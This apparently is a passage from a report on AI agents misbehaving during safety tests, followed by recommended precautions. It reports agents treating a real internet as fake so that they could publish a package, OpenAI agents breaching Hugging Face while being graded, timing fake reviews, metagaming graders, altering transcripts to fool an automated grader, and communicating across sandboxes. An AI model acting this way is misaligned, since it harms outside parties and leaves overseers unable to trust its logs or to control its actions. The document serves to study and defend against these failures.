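Mythos 5's belief that the internet was fake may also be an excuse. It had already written that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, so the belief allowed it to continue. Its reasoning can't show whether it concluded this from the evidence or because it was convenient. AISI has the same difficulty with its own case and says the evidence is mixed. An agent that times a fake review to look independent clearly expects someone to read it, but it might do the same for a fictional reader in an exercise.

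In both errors, the agent is wrong about whether it is in a test. The OpenAI agents made a different error. They correctly believed that they were being graded, and many also recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside the scope of their task. An agent being tested can still harm somebody, and it can act badly even when it understands both facts. Opus 4.7 also continued after it recognised that a target was real.

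The OpenAI agents also show that models can think hard about a test and still misunderstand it. They studied the published grading method in detail, but OpenAI was using another one. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how one is being trained or graded in order to score better.

A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software it runs with. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the prompt and software of an OpenAI product. This suggests that the July runs are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attack such systems. But a model might behave well in the new test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

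The same uncertainty affects the simulated towns and fisheries. An agent that set fire to a building in Emergence World may have treated the fire as a move in a game, and one that obeyed the law may have done so because it suspected it was being watched. These errors bias the results in opposite directions, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming that real agents would always behave better, or always worse, than simulated ones. A simulation can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but estimating how often it would occur with real tools requires evidence from settings that the model has reason to believe are real, with protection for anyone it could harm.

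### Precautions for real tools

Microsoft advises keeping TinyTroupe's simulations away from real mechanisms, but experimenters can follow that advice only if they know which mechanisms are real. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that their test machines could reach the internet until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts, about three months after the earliest incidents. Testers therefore need to check isolation by trying to get out of the test environment, both before and during a run. They also need to check whether agents can reach each other. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents in separate sandboxes could still communicate.

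Permissions should cover only what the task requires. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but their access also let them send emails and create accounts. AISI now plans to control which parts of the network agents can reach during its hacking exercises, and to require a reason for granting any internet access. The prompt should also state which systems are off limits, though many of the OpenAI agents knew they were acting outside their task and carried on.

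The runtime can wait for approval before taking actions that can't easily be undone, such as publishing software or deleting data. The gates proposed after the Emergence World experiment work similarly. OpenAI already has a version of this for its coding product, in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested.

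Approval must come from someone with the authority to give it. The agents on the message board had rules for holds, vetoes and permission to proceed, and often followed them conscientiously, but every decision came from another agent in the same group. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code was outside the group and had the authority to do so.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI plans to reward models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An option to leave usually kept Claude Opus 4's conversations from reaching their strangest phase, and an agent with an impossible task may need a similar option. A working channel to a human would at least remove one of the reasons agents gave for not reporting problems.

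Finally, testers need records of what agents do as well as what they say, stored where the agents can't change them. Some of the OpenAI agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, in order to fool the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the alterations they found were small tests. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

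Independent records can reveal activity that a transcript does not show. AISI discovered its incident when a security system detected unusual data leaving the network, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun three days earlier, so AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has used lessons from this incident to improve the monitoring.

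Someone also has to act on an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
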